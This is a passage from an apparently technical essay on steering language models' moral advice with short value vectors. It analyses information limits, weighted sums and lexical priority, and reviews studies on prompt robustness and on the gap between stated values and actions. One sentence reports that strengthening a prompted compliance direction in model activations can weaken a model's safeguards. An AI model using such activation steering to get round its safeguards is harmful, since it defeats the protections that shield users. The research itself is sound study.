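The target values moved a long way. On a questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-4o scored 5.5 for benevolence by default, 5.9 with the strengthening prompt and 1.2 with the suppressing one. By contrast, Kim and colleagues found that the written replies of Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet hardly changed when the prompt rejected benevolence. The models differ, but so do the tasks, and it is easier to tick "not like me at all" than to write advice that disregards a friend.

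The circle also can't always show whether a model is wrong to keep neighbouring values close together. Benevolence and universalism are neighbours, and few people put one at the top and reject the other. If universalism is set to +2 and benevolence is negative, moving benevolence back towards neutral brings the reply closer to the usual human pattern. But someone who finds out about a friend's tax evasion may hold this unusual combination of values, believing that everyone who depends on public money matters a great deal and that the friend should get no special protection. That view is coherent and clearly favours reporting the friend. A model that restores some of the missing benevolence may suggest a private talk first, giving the person who set the vector advice based on more typical values than their own.

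## What a finite vector cannot express

The person in that example could at least state their values in the vector, but others can't because it has no way to record what they believe. A model that follows the vector perfectly will still give them the wrong advice.

### Counting the vectors

Choosing one of the 117,649 vectors that six moral foundations with seven levels allow takes log₂ 117,649 = 16.8 bits, or 17 yes-or-no questions.

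There are 117,649 possible vectors, enough that most will be held out of training, but few for describing moral outlooks. If the world's eight billion people were spread evenly over the vectors, about 68,000 would share each one. People's verdicts on particular cases can differ in many more ways. Twenty yes-or-no dilemmas have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets of verdicts, and a model that gives one verdict per dilemma for each vector can produce at most about 11% of them. With 30 dilemmas, it can produce at most about 0.01%. Nobody holds most of these sets, because verdicts on similar dilemmas tend to go together. The count therefore gives only an upper limit on the loss, which depends on how people's views vary.

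Two people who share a vector c and send the same request x get replies from the same distribution, p(y | x, c). Within such a group, the model can't adapt to individuals any better than a model with a single style for everybody. Suppose 100 people with the same vector ask whether someone should report a friend who evades tax, and 70 of them think the person should. The model can give at most 70 of the 100 the advice they want, on average, unless the others explain their views in the request.

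Doubling the number of levels from 7 to 14 adds one bit per value, or six bits in all. But levels closer together than the measurement error add little information, and even on a continuous scale, two people with the same six numbers get the same treatment.

### Four people the vector misdescribes

| Person | More levels | More dimensions | Rules between dimensions | Settings that depend on context |
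|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies to spare feelings, never to protect a reputation | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Never lets loyalty outweigh cruelty | Only with very unequal weights | No | Yes | No |
| Finds loyalty and public duty incomparable | No | No | Yes, if the rule can leave a choice open | No |
| Holds a value with no dimension | No | Yes | No | No |

One person lies to spare a friend's feelings, such as by praising a dull poem, but would never lie to hide a mistake at work. Someone else may do the opposite. If both lie about equally often, both get a medium setting for honesty, which doesn't distinguish between them. A finer scale would only record more exactly how often they lie.

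Other dimensions help if the numbers in the vector are read as weights. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for care, 0.5 for honesty and 0.2 for reputation. When the stakes are equal, care outweighs honesty, so the person praises the poem, and honesty outweighs reputation, so they admit the mistake. But if three times as much is at stake for reputation as for honesty, reputation totals 0.6 and honesty 0.5, and the model recommends a lie that this person would never tell.

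A rule against lying to protect a reputation fixes this. So does a separate honesty setting for each context, but six values in ten contexts need 60 settings, and the model has to recognise which context applies. If the friend wants to send the poem to a publisher, the request involves both feelings and a reputation. (Gong and colleagues' learned codes vary with the request, but they have no names that a user could set.)

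In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue that "honesty" covers several distinct values. One person qualifies every claim to match the evidence, another watches for ways their words could mislead, and a third says what feels true to them even when it is risky. All three could score high on a single honesty dimension.

The rule "never lets loyalty outweigh cruelty" gives kindness what philosophers call lexical priority over loyalty. Loyalty matters only between equally kind replies, just as a dictionary compares the second letters of words only when the first letters are the same. If a judge scores replies for kindness and loyalty from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/6, the smallest loss of kindness must outweigh the largest gain in loyalty, so kindness needs more than six times the weight of loyalty. When weights have seven levels from 0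 to 1, the largest ratio between nonzero weights is exactly six, which produces a tie. Giving loyalty a weight of zero doesn't help, because loyalty would then not count even between equally kind replies.

Weights of 7 and 1 would put one value strictly above another, but ranking six values this way takes weights of 1, 7, 49, 343, 2,401 and 16,807. If the scores are continuous, no finite weight is large enough.

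A simpler option is to compare kindness first and use loyalty only to break ties. But exact ties are rare on a fine scale, so loyalty would rarely count, and a judge's error of 0.01 in kindness could decide the advice. A developer could instead discard all replies below 0.7 for kindness and pick the most loyal of the rest. Someone then has to choose the threshold, and among the remaining replies loyalty can still outweigh a little cruelty.

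A person may find two values incomparable. They think that neither loyalty to the friend nor duty to the public is better, but they don't think the two are equally good either. A standard way to distinguish this from a tie is to make one option slightly better. If reporting and keeping quiet were equal, a small advantage for one would settle the matter. But this person is just as undecided after learning that the tax office will waive a small fee if they report.

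Totals can't represent values that can't be traded off, because any two totals are either equal or one is larger. More levels make ties rarer, and more dimensions don't help if the model still adds everything up. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge in *Position* that many value pluralists believe values can't be traded off, and that this view is incompatible with benchmarks for steering trade-offs, as it is with most of machine learning.

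A range of weights comes closer. The weight on loyalty could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, with the rest on public duty, and the model would recommend a reply only if it wins at every weight in the range. If keeping quiet scores (1, 0) and reporting scores (0, 1), neither wins at every weight. Raising the score for reporting to (0.1, 1) doesn't change that, just as the waived fee changed nothing for the person. A range takes two numbers per value instead of one, and the developer has to decide what the model does when no reply wins, such as whether it sets out both options.

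A vector cannot express a value that has no dimension. Suppose someone cares most about privacy and thinks nobody should pass on what a friend told them about money. The six foundations have no setting for privacy. A seventh dimension would fix this, but it would raise the number of vectors to 823,543 and need its own definition, labels and judge. Other people would want other dimensions. Klingefjord and colleagues interviewed 500 Americans about how a chatbot should answer three questions and ended up with 85 values after merging duplicates.

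More dimensions also spread survey data more thinly, as they do training data. Even with six values at seven levels, a survey of 10,000 people has fewer than one person for every ten combinations. Wu and Bodhwani suggest supplementing data from sparse groups with data from others, as long as researchers state their assumptions. They also recommend testing models on questions that different groups answer similarly, because a model with finer categories may show differences that don't exist between people.

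### What a weighted sum leaves out

A weighted sum can also miss a good reply when the vector describes the person correctly. Suppose three replies to the tax question have these scores for care and authority:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (0, 1)
- C: (0.45, 0.45)

Suppose reply A scores 1 on care and 0 on authority, reply B scores 0 on care and 1 on authority, and reply C scores 0.45 on both. With weight w on care and 1 − w on authority, their totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so C never wins, even though neither A nor B is better than C on both values. On a graph with one value on each axis, C lies just below the line that joins A and B, and a weighted sum can only select replies on or above that line. If C scored 0.55 on both values, it would win for any w between 0.45 and 0.55.

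A target of (0.45, 0.45) selects reply C, because C is at distance 0 from the target and the other replies are at distance 0.71. But the target would still select C if another reply scored (0.6, 0.6), which is better on both values.

Choosing A or B by a coin toss gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which beats C on both values, but each answer is still one-sided. A defender of weighted sums could say that this average makes C unnecessary, and it may be good enough for a system that handles thousands of small requests. However, the person with the tax-evading friend probably asks once and gets advice that ignores either the friend or the law. If they ask again, they may get the opposite advice.

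Training on preferences still gives C some probability, because it multiplies each reply's base probability by exp(r/β) instead of always choosing the reply with the highest reward. With equal base probabilities and equal weights on the two values, C makes up 23% of replies at β = 0.1 but only 0.3% at β = 0.01, so stronger training towards the weighted sum makes the balanced reply rarer.

Other formulas do select C. One takes the lower of the two scores, which is 0 for A and B and 0.45 for C. Another adds the square roots of the scores, which gives 1 for A and B and 1.34 for C. In *Position*, Sorensen and colleagues define trade-off steering to allow any function that combines several scores into one, so a developer could change the formula and keep the vector. The formula would then affect the advice as much as the settings do, and the user should be able to find out which formula the developer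 chose.

### Which pairs need an adjustable trade-off

Users need to set the balance between two values only if the values favour different replies. In a study from September 2026, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tried to predict which pairs of objectives conflict before training a model on them. They used MODPO, a 2024 extension of DPO to two objectives. Its loss for a pair of replies is −log σ(z), with

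z = [βd − (1 − w)m] / w

The term d measures how far training has shifted the model towards the more helpful reply and away from the other. The margin m is how much higher a reward model scores the more helpful reply on the second objective, and w is the weight on helpfulness. With w = 0.5 and m = 1, z is positive only when βd exceeds 0.5, so training pushes harder towards the more helpful reply. With the same w and m = −1, z is positive when βd exceeds −0.5, so training allows some shift towards the other reply. Each value of w requires training a separate model.

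Tsoi and Dönmez tested two predictors:

- *Conflict rate:* the share of reply pairs in which one reply is better on the first objective and the other is better on the second.
- *Score correlation:* the correlation between the two objectives' scores on replies to 400 prompts from a model that has not yet had preference training.

The experiments always used helpfulness as the first objective. The second objective came from either HelpSteer, which people scored, or UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored. The base models were Llama-2-7B for HelpSteer and Alpaca-7B for UltraFeedback, both from 2023.

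| Second objective | Dataset | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | HelpSteer | 0.98 | 3% | All |
| Coherence | HelpSteer | 0.91 | 7% | All |
| Complexity | HelpSteer | 0.10 | 20% | 2 of 5 |
| Longer replies | HelpSteer | −0.16 | 23% | Only 0.9 |
| Shorter replies | HelpSteer | 0.16 | 77% | None |
| Honesty | UltraFeedback | 0.85 | 18% | None |
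| Instruction following | UltraFeedback | 0.88 | 16% | None |
| Truthfulness | UltraFeedback | 0.81 | 19% | None |

The predictors worked fairly well on HelpSteer. Correctness and coherence improved along with helpfulness at every weight, while models that favoured short replies became less helpful. Tsoi and Dönmez say that a dial for objectives that reinforce each other would offer a false choice.

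On UltraFeedback, the high correlations suggested that the objectives were compatible, but every model got worse on the second objective. The models had also started to write repetitive replies of up to about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez limited repetition during generation, replies became less than half as long on average and scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. On HelpSteer, the same change hardly affected the scores. Much of the apparent conflict on UltraFeedback may therefore have come from bad text, or from a reward model that penalizes repetition.

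Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that the predictors work for human-annotated data but not for AI-annotated data. Two datasets are too few to establish this, especially since they also differ in size, base model and objectives. Each result also comes from a single training run.

None of the objectives was a moral foundation, but a developer could calculate the conflict rate for care and authority from any pairs of replies labelled for both. But an average over all requests could be misleading. If the two values conflict in only 3% of pairs, and all those pairs are about personal advice, someone who wants such advice still needs both settings.

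The study also measured the error that results from having few levels. Tsoi and Dönmez trained Alpaca-7B models at several weights that trade off helpfulness against harmlessness, and used the nearest model when a user requested a weight in between. Compared with a model trained at the requested weight, the helpfulness score was off by an average of 2.0 points with three trained weights and 1.1 with six. The harmlessness score was off by 2.8 and 2.3. Averaging the parameters of the two neighbouring models in the set of six reduced the error to 1.2 for harmlessness but left it at 1.1 for helpfulness, so a developer can offer intermediate levels without training a model for each, though with some error.

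### Describing values in prose

A sentence can state directly that someone lies to spare feelings but never to protect a reputation. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured how much information such descriptions preserve. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) some of a person's ratings, such as toxicity ratings of chatbot replies, and asked it to describe the person's values. They then trained Gemma 2 9B (2024) to predict other ratings from these descriptions and tested it on people outside its training data.

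The measure is the model's average loss L, which is lower when it gives the person's actual rating a higher probability:

share preserved = (L without information − L with the profile) / (L without information − L with the original ratings)

If the three losses are 1.00, 0.86 and 0.80, the share is 0.14/0.20, or 70%. On all four large datasets, profiles preserved more than 70% of the usable information. They were also more informative than demographic details, except on OpinionQA, where political affiliation is a strong predictor.

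Sorensen and colleagues also tested a much shorter code. From 100 candidate profiles, they picked sets of two, four or eight that together predicted people's ratings best, and assigned each person to one profile. Two profiles preserved 60% of the information on toxicity ratings and 51% on OpinionQA. On both, eight did about as well as individual profiles. Choosing among eight profiles takes only three bits, so a short code can work well when people's opinions fall into a few groups.

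On hate-speech ratings and moral judgements, small sets of profiles preserved much less than individual profiles. The moral judgements are the closest to the subject of a value vector, but their "raters" were about 4,500 values, rights and duties rather than people. The result shows that thousands of named values can't be reduced to eight profiles, but it doesn't show how many a human population needs. Sorensen and colleagues also didn't test numerical vectors, so it is unclear whether six settings would preserve more or less than eight profiles.

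They then checked whether the predictions followed from the words in the profiles. For each question, they took the two profiles with the most different predictions and asked Gemini which prediction belonged to which profile. Gemini was right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. In one case, a profile about the collective good led to a 94% probability that refusing a vaccine was immoral, and one about individual liberty led to a 92% probability that it was moral. The test uses only the profiles with the most different predictions, so it doesn't show how well the model handles small differences in wording.

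A profile can also be convincing but wrong, because several sets of values can explain the same ratings. Sorensen and colleagues warn that the model may pick one arbitrarily. They also point out that people may not want a system to infer and expose their values.

Klingefjord and colleagues start from interviews instead of ratings. A chatbot based on GPT-4 (2023) asked participants what they would pay attention to when making a particular choice, and turned their answers into "values cards". Each card lists these considerations, except those that are only a means to something else. For example, a card about choosing a restaurant for dinner with a friend could include whether it allows an intimate conversation, but not whether it is open.

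Participants then read stories about people who moved from one value to another in a given context, and voted on whether the people had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers recorded the second value as wiser in that context. The resulting "moral graph" can rank one kind of honesty higher for someone in distress and another kind higher in a different context. About 4% of conflicts remain unresolved, and the model has to use its own judgement in those cases.

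But the moral graph is meant to guide one model for everybody. If a majority decides how the model should be honest with someone who is grieving, the model still follows the majority when it talks to a person who disagrees. A value vector handles context more crudely but lets each person choose their own settings.

In the trial, 89% of participants felt well represented. This can't be compared with the 70% for value profiles, because Klingefjord and colleagues didn't test whether the cards predict what people choose. Their evidence that values depend on context is mixed. Participants endorsed cards written for their own question 38.2% of the time and cards written for the other questions 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as evidence that the cards generalise, but it also suggests that many of the values weren't specific to one context. The cards each participant saw had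 been selected for similarity to their own value, which probably made the two rates more alike.

### Can one vector describe a model?

Context also matters when researchers use a vector to describe a model's own values. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, claimed in September that no single static vector can describe those values accurately. They gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey in each of 625 contexts, which differed in economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. They converted the answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values and represented each model as a distribution of scores.

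The contexts changed the scores for power, stimulation and hedonism most, and hardly affected those for benevolence and universalism. An average can hide such changes. A model that scores 0.5 for power in every context has the same average as one that scores 0.2 in half the contexts and 0.8 in the other half.

But for comparing models with people, averages work well. Zhang and colleagues split the squared distance between two distributions into a part due to their averages and a part due to their spread:

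W² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + difference in spread

The averages account for about 91.9% of the squared distance between models and national populations. Since √0.919 ≈ 0.96, a static vector of averages would capture about 96% of the distance itself.

The prompts also described a person's situation, so some of the changes may come from the model playing a role. The finding doesn't rule out a static vector as an input, because the reply depends on both x and c. A model with a constant setting for authority can still defer more to a court than to a rude manager.

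### Why use a short vector anyway?

A user can read six settings in a few seconds and change one of them. A developer can calculate which settings differ between two people and by how much, or track how one person's settings change over the years. Two prose profiles may describe the same values in different words, so someone has to interpret them before comparing them.

The main advantage of a finite vector over a written profile is that a developer can test its settings systematically. Six values with seven levels each have 42 individual settings and 735 combinations of two settings for different values, few enough to test them all on a standard set of requests. If a user complains about some advice, the developer can look up the vector, change only one setting, such as the one for authority, and generate new replies to see whether that setting affected the advice. A developer can also delete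 a sentence from a profile and generate new replies, but there is no complete list of profiles to test in advance.

Klingefjord and colleagues include auditability among their criteria for any standard used to align a model. People should be able to find out which values influenced a reply and what those values mean. A vector helps with the first requirement because the log records exactly which settings the model received, but the meaning of those settings is less clear. "Authority 0.5" may be a target or a weight, and "authority" may refer to parents, priests or courts.

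A short vector also reveals less about a person than a page of prose does, although they may still not want others to know that they set authority low.

A developer could use a vector for general priorities and add a few sentences for exceptions, such as "never advise me to lie to protect a reputation". The vector's settings would still be easy to compare and test, and the sentences could cover some cases that the settings can't express. But if an exception conflicts with a setting, the model needs a rule for which one to follow. Sorensen and colleagues leave open how models handle conflicting statements even within one prose profile.

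## When the model does not follow the vector

A developer can test all 42 settings of a six-value vector on a standard set of requests, but the results only hold for the wording, role and kind of task in the test. Robustness here means that the same vector produces the same values in the replies when something irrelevant changes. Four kinds of change come up in practice:

- *Wording and order:* "authority high, care low" becomes "care: low; authority: high".
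- *Role:* the system prompt makes the model a friendly tax adviser instead of a plain assistant.
- *Preceding conversation:* the user plans a holiday with the model before asking about the friend who evades tax.
- *Task:* the model fills in a questionnaire, gives advice, or acts, for example by filing the report itself.

A model that ignores the vector is perfectly robust to rewording, so robustness means little unless changing the settings also changes the advice. Suppose a model advises reporting a friend in 80% of replies when authority is set high and 20% when it is set low, a difference of 60 points. If rewording the vector shifts these shares by only 5 points, the setting largely determines the advice, but if it shifts them by 40, the wording matters almost as much as the user's values.

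### Wording

In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) changed both the wording and the role. They told 12 models, from Llama-2-7B-chat (2023) to GPT-5.2 (2025), to endorse or reject one moral value, then gave them the Political Compass Test. The test uses 62 propositions to score respondents from −10 to 10 on two axes, economic (left to right) and social (libertarian to authoritarian).

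In the first version, the prompt described the model's morality through answers to a moral questionnaire, which either all supported the value or all opposed it. The second version just named the value and told the model that it strongly endorsed or rejected it. The other two reused the questionnaire answers but changed the model's role. In one, the model predicted how a person with those answers would respond to the political test. In the other, it played a political strategist choosing the responses most likely to attract a voter with those answers.

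The table shows the average change from rejecting a value to endorsing it, first on the economic axis and then on the social one. Positive numbers mean further right or more authoritarian.

| Value | Answers listed, own view | Value named, own view | Prediction for a person | Strategist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.8, −3.7 | −7.3, −5.5 | −5.9, −4.9 | −7.4, −5.3 |
| Fairness | −6.5, −3.9 | −6.5, −4.3 | −6.4, −4.8 | −8.4, −5.6 |
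| Loyalty | 1.8, 5.4 | 1.0, 8.6 | 1.8, 6.6 | 1.9, 8.3 |
| Authority | 2.9, 6.8 | 2.9, 9.1 | 2.8, 7.5 | 3.6, 9.3 |
| Purity | 0.6, 4.8 | 0.8, 7.2 | 0.0, 5.3 | 1.2, 7.1 |
| Utilitarianism | 2.4, 2.0 | 1.3, 1.0 | 2.8, 2.8 | 3.5, 4.6 |
| Deontology | −1.5, −0.7 | −2.2, 0.9 | −1.1, −1.5 | −1.5, −1.7 |

Yuan and colleagues emphasise that almost every value moved the models in the same direction under both wordings. The exception was deontology, which changed direction on the social axis, though both changes were small and the models disagreed with each other. But the size of the change depended a lot on the wording. Naming loyalty moved the models 8.6 points on the social axis, while listing answers that express loyalty moved them 5.4. Asking for a prediction instead of the model's own view made less difference than changing the wording. A developer who tunes "loyalty high" with one wording can't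 assume that another wording will have an equally strong effect.

Milder rewording seems to matter less. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, tested ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a questionnaire for Schwartz's values and on 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on requests for advice on Reddit, with each option expressing a different value. The researchers had five language models rewrite every prompt to make it clearer, and measured how much the results varied across the five versions. The standard deviation was 9.3% of the mean for questionnaire scores and 2.5% for the share of choices that went to each value. When the prompt asked for the option that fits a named value, it was 1.8%.

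These low figures describe totals over thousands of questions, which can hide changes in individual answers. If a rewording changes 5% of answers from A to B and another 5% from B to A, the totals stay the same even though one user in ten gets different advice.

### Role

In the political test, the strategist role produced the largest changes for most values. Endorsing authority instead of rejecting it moved the models 9.3 points on the social axis in that role, compared with 6.8 when they gave their own view. Part of this difference is legitimate, because a strategist who wants to attract a voter has a reason to exaggerate. The difference is still a problem for a developer who calibrates a setting in one role and uses it in another.

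The models' defaults seem to interfere more when the models give their own view than when they predict someone else's. GPT-4o rated, from 1 to 5, how well the models' reasons were based on the assigned value. For utilitarianism, the average was 3.3 for the models' own views and 4.3 for their predictions. For care, which chat models already favour, the averages were nearly the same (4.4 and 4.5).

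The models also differed in ways the averages don't show. When models gave their own view, care moved the average towards the libertarian end, but Yuan and colleagues' figures imply that three of the 12 models moved the other way, assuming every model moved. Model size had no simple effect either. Among four Qwen2.5 models (2024), the one with 32 billion parameters gave the most strong answers and switched sides most often. The 7-billion model did both least, and the 14- and 72-billion models were mostly in between.

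Yuan and colleagues compared the models with two groups of 30 people, one that mostly endorsed utilitarianism and one that mostly rejected it. The endorsers were 0.8 points further right on the economic axis and 1.9 points more authoritarian on the social axis. The models' social shift was similar, at 2.0 points, but their economic shift was three times as large, at 2.4 points. Some exaggeration was expected, because the models were told to agree or disagree with every utilitarian item, whereas the people only leaned one way. Still, the comparison suggests a form of spillover, in which a setting meant for advice about a friend may also introduce political opinions that the user doesn't hold.

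Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured the effect of roles more generally. They gave 15 models from 2024 and 2025 the descriptions of 100 invented people. In each role, the models answered the 30 items of a moral foundations questionnaire ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5. The benchmark has two measures:

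- *Moral robustness* is R = 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a model's ten answers to the same item in the same role, averaged over all items and roles.
- *Moral susceptibility*, S, is the standard deviation between roles of a model's average answer to an item, averaged over the items.

A model that always answers an item about authority with 4 as a soldier and 1 as an artist is both highly robust and highly susceptible. The table converts R back into σ, so both quantities are in points on the questionnaire's scale.

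| Model | Variation between repeats (σ) | Variation between roles (S) | S/σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.10 | 1.04 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.23 | 0.71 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 2 |

Model family accounted for 96% of the variation in the logarithm of R. The two Claude models were by far the most robust, followed by the GPT and Gemini models, and the Llama, DeepSeek and Grok models were the least robust. Although R differed 33-fold, even the least robust models varied by only about 0.3 points between repeats.

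Costa and colleagues' measure of robustness, R, is narrower than the definition used here. They ran the same prompt ten times, so R only captures randomness in sampling, which they kept low by setting the temperature to 0.1. At higher temperatures, R fell quickly and the models they tested became more alike. A model with a high R could still change its answer when someone rewords the question.

The researchers infer that robustness comes mainly from post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a chat model, and susceptibility mainly from pre-training. The first inference is plausible but unproven, because families also differ in their pre-training data. The second depends on finding no family effect on susceptibility. Family accounted for 54% of the variation in S, which was not statistically significant, but 15 models are too few to rule out an effect.

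Without a role, the models' average score for authority was 2.6. One role raised it to 4.6 and another lowered it to 1.6. None of these prompts contained a value vector, but if a developer's system prompt contains a role like either of these, "authority medium" may produce quite different advice than it would without the role.

### Trained defaults and prompted values

A model may express a value by default or because it was prompted to. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared what happens inside the model in the two cases, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and two other small models from 2024. They collected replies to real users' questions, once without a system prompt and once with a prompt that prioritised one of Schwartz's values. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value, and the differences in average activations gave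 an "intrinsic" and a "prompted" direction for each value.

The two directions partly overlap, and the shared part seems to carry the meaning of the value. A two-dimensional plot of the shared parts for all ten values roughly reproduced the groups on Schwartz's circle, but a plot of the differences did not.

The intrinsic and prompted parts that don't overlap have different effects. Adding only the intrinsic part gave more varied replies, while adding only the prompted part made the model repeat words for the value itself. For achievement, frequent words were "provide", "consider" and "term" with the intrinsic part, and "achieve", "excellence" and "goal" with the prompted part. A judge that looks for words for the value could therefore overestimate how well a prompt works.

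The difference between the prompted and intrinsic directions was also similar across the ten values, with an average cosine of 0.48. Han and colleagues conclude that prompting adds a general tendency to comply with instructions. Strengthening this tendency helped Qwen follow an unrelated instruction about grammatical gender in translations, but not one about strict formatting, which seems to have been beyond its ability. They also report that the tendency can weaken a model's safeguards.

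The next table shows how much each direction increased the expression of values in Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over ten values and five languages. The last two rows show each direction's effect after the researchers removed its overlap with the other direction.

| Direction added | Questionnaire ratings (1–6) | Written answers (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.04 |
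| Intrinsic without overlap | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Prompted without overlap | 1.62 | 0.52 |

Han and colleagues take the results as evidence that the prompted direction contains extra information that makes it better at steering. It clearly steers better on the questionnaire, but the advantage nearly disappears in written answers, even though the scale is longer. The compliance component may mostly help a model select the requested option on a questionnaire.

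A vector that opposes a trained default, such as "care low", may fail most often on the requests where it matters most. The prompt activates the concept of care along with a tendency to obey, but the model can express care without being prompted to. Han and colleagues found neurons tied to intrinsic expression that respond to situations in which a value usually matters, even when nobody names the value. A question about a frightened friend could therefore activate care while the instruction works against it. This explanation is an inference, because the value prompts in Han and colleagues' experiments asked the model to prioritise a value, not to reject one. If correct, it would help explain why Kim and colleagues' negative settings for benevolence had so little effect on some models.

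### Earlier acts in the context

Most conversations contain more than a vector and a question. *Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, September 2026) tested whether an unrelated good or bad deed earlier in the prompt changes a model's later choice. In one example, the model acts as Alex, whose utility provider has credited him with €30 by mistake, and has to choose whether Alex returns all, half or none of it. Before the question, the prompt mentions something Alex did last week, which human annotators had rated as good, neutral or bad.

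The eight models date from 2024 and 2025 and have between 1 and 9 billion parameters. La Cava and Tagarelli measured the probability of each option and rotated the letters A, B and C among them, so that a preference for one letter wouldn't be mistaken for a moral choice.

In Gemma 2 9B (2024), the most moral option was 15.4 points more probable after a good deed than after a bad one, with a 95% interval from 6.8 to 24.6. The difference was between 2 and 6 points in four other models and statistically indistinguishable from zero in the remaining three. Most of the difference came from good deeds, which raised the probability of the moral option by 9.7 points in Gemma 2 9B compared with a neutral event. No model showed a clear change after a bad deed.

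In four models, the effect was weaker when someone other than Alex had done the good deed. This suggests that these models partly treated the deed as evidence about Alex's character, which is reasonable for a model that has to play him. But in three models, another person's good deed still changed Alex's choice, which is harder to justify.

A model can retain the history even when it doesn't affect the model's choice. In OLMo 2 7B, a good deed raised the probability of the moral option by just 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. Yet the activations ranked a good history above a neutral one in 75% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The history might therefore affect a choice that the developer didn't test.

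The prompts had no value vector, so it is unclear whether an explicit setting for honesty would remove the effect. If it didn't, two users with the same vector could get different advice about the friend because one had first mentioned volunteering at a shelter and the other had mentioned the weather. This would add to the fading of value settings that Liscio and colleagues observed over ten turns.

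### Stated values and chosen actions

Changing the task can matter more than rewording the prompt. Huang and colleagues compared how each of their ten models ranked values in the questionnaire with the values behind its choices in the Reddit scenarios. The correlation averaged 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the 47 people in the study, so the mismatch is not unique to language models.

Some of the failure to follow the vector may come from the scenarios. The choices of any two of the ten models correlated at 0.99 to 1.00, and the models' average correlated at 0.99 with the human average. If the option written for power is usually bad advice, most respondents will avoid it whatever they think of power. The choices would then partly measure the quality of the options.

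Huang and colleagues also tested direct instructions on four of the models. When asked to pick the option that best fits a named value, the models were right 88.7% of the time. When told to answer as a person who strongly holds that value, they were slightly less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, 3.9 points on average and 6.6 for achievement. Models like these can follow one value reasonably well when the options are clear and each stands for a different value.

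With many values, the results are worse. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values matters more, and ranked 16 values by the answers. They then had the models choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas and ranked the values again by those choices. How closely the two rankings agreed depended heavily on which answers the researchers allowed. When every model had to pick a side in both tasks, the rank correlation for Llama 3.1 405B (2024) was about 0.2. Letting it answer "depends" or "equal" in the first task raised this to about 0.7, because only its firm preferences then counted. When the same answers were also allowed in the dilemmas, the correlations for many models fell to zero or below, because so few decisions remained.

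Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of the 16 values into the system prompt before the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to the ranking and often moved them further away, as it consistently did in the Claude models, even though a model's own ranking should have been an easy vector to follow. The researchers cite earlier work in which a similar method improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only 4% with six.

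The closest test of a discrete value vector is in a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating the Value-Action Gap in Small Language Models using Moral Foundations Theory* (Lekkerkerker, 2026). Lekkerkerker set six moral foundations to HIGH or LOW in all 64 combinations and gave three small models from 2024 two tasks for each of 616 scenarios. In one task, the model stated how far it agreed with a value in that context. In the other, it chose one of six actions, ranging from strongly for the value to strongly against it. A model contradicted itself if it agreed with the value in one task and went against it in the other.

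| Model | Contradictions without a vector (of 616) | Vectors that reduced contradictions (of 64) | Vectors that narrowed the average gap (of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 199 | 13 | 41 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 62 | 16 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 480 | 45 | 39 |

The last two columns give conflicting results for Llama because they measure different things. A model's answer can move from strong to mild disagreement, which narrows the gap but does not remove the contradiction.

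Gemma disagreed in only about 7% of its answers. If it had picked that 7% at random in each task, it would have contradicted itself in 2 × 0.07 × 0.93 = 13% of scenarios. The actual rate over all conditions was 13.5%, so although Gemma appears to be the most consistent model, and Lekkerkerker calls it robust, there is little sign that its stated values were related to its actions.

These counts also don't show whether a model followed the vector. A model that agrees with everything in both tasks has no contradictions, whatever the settings. The thesis describes some answers that followed the settings, such as those of a model that rejected equality only when both care and fairness were low. But it also reports that Qwen's reasoning often identified the assigned profile correctly, while its final answer went back to disagreement.

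Larger models that reason at length have a similar problem. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 4,941 scenarios, open and proprietary models generated dialogue that diverged from their stated values, even when they first reasoned explicitly about values.

### Why a questionnaire score is not enough

A questionnaire item such as "respect for authority is something all children need to learn" almost repeats the setting "authority high", so the model only has to match the two and answer "agree". The question about the friend doesn't mention authority. The model has to infer that the tax office is an authority, weigh that against the friend's distress, and write advice that reflects the result.

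The questionnaire and the request for advice are different inputs x in the conditional distribution p(y | x, c), so a change in c can have a large effect for one and none for the other. Suppose switching authority from low to high raises two models' questionnaire scores from 2 to 5. The first model then advises reporting the friend in 80% of replies instead of 20%, while the second gives the same advice as before. Because the two models have identical questionnaire scores, the scores can't show which model's advice the vector changes.

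A low correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its choices doesn't prove that control has failed. Huang and colleagues' models had a correlation of 0.32 but usually chose the right option when the prompt named a value. A developer has to change the vector and measure the model's advice before claiming that the vector controls it.

### When refusing is correct

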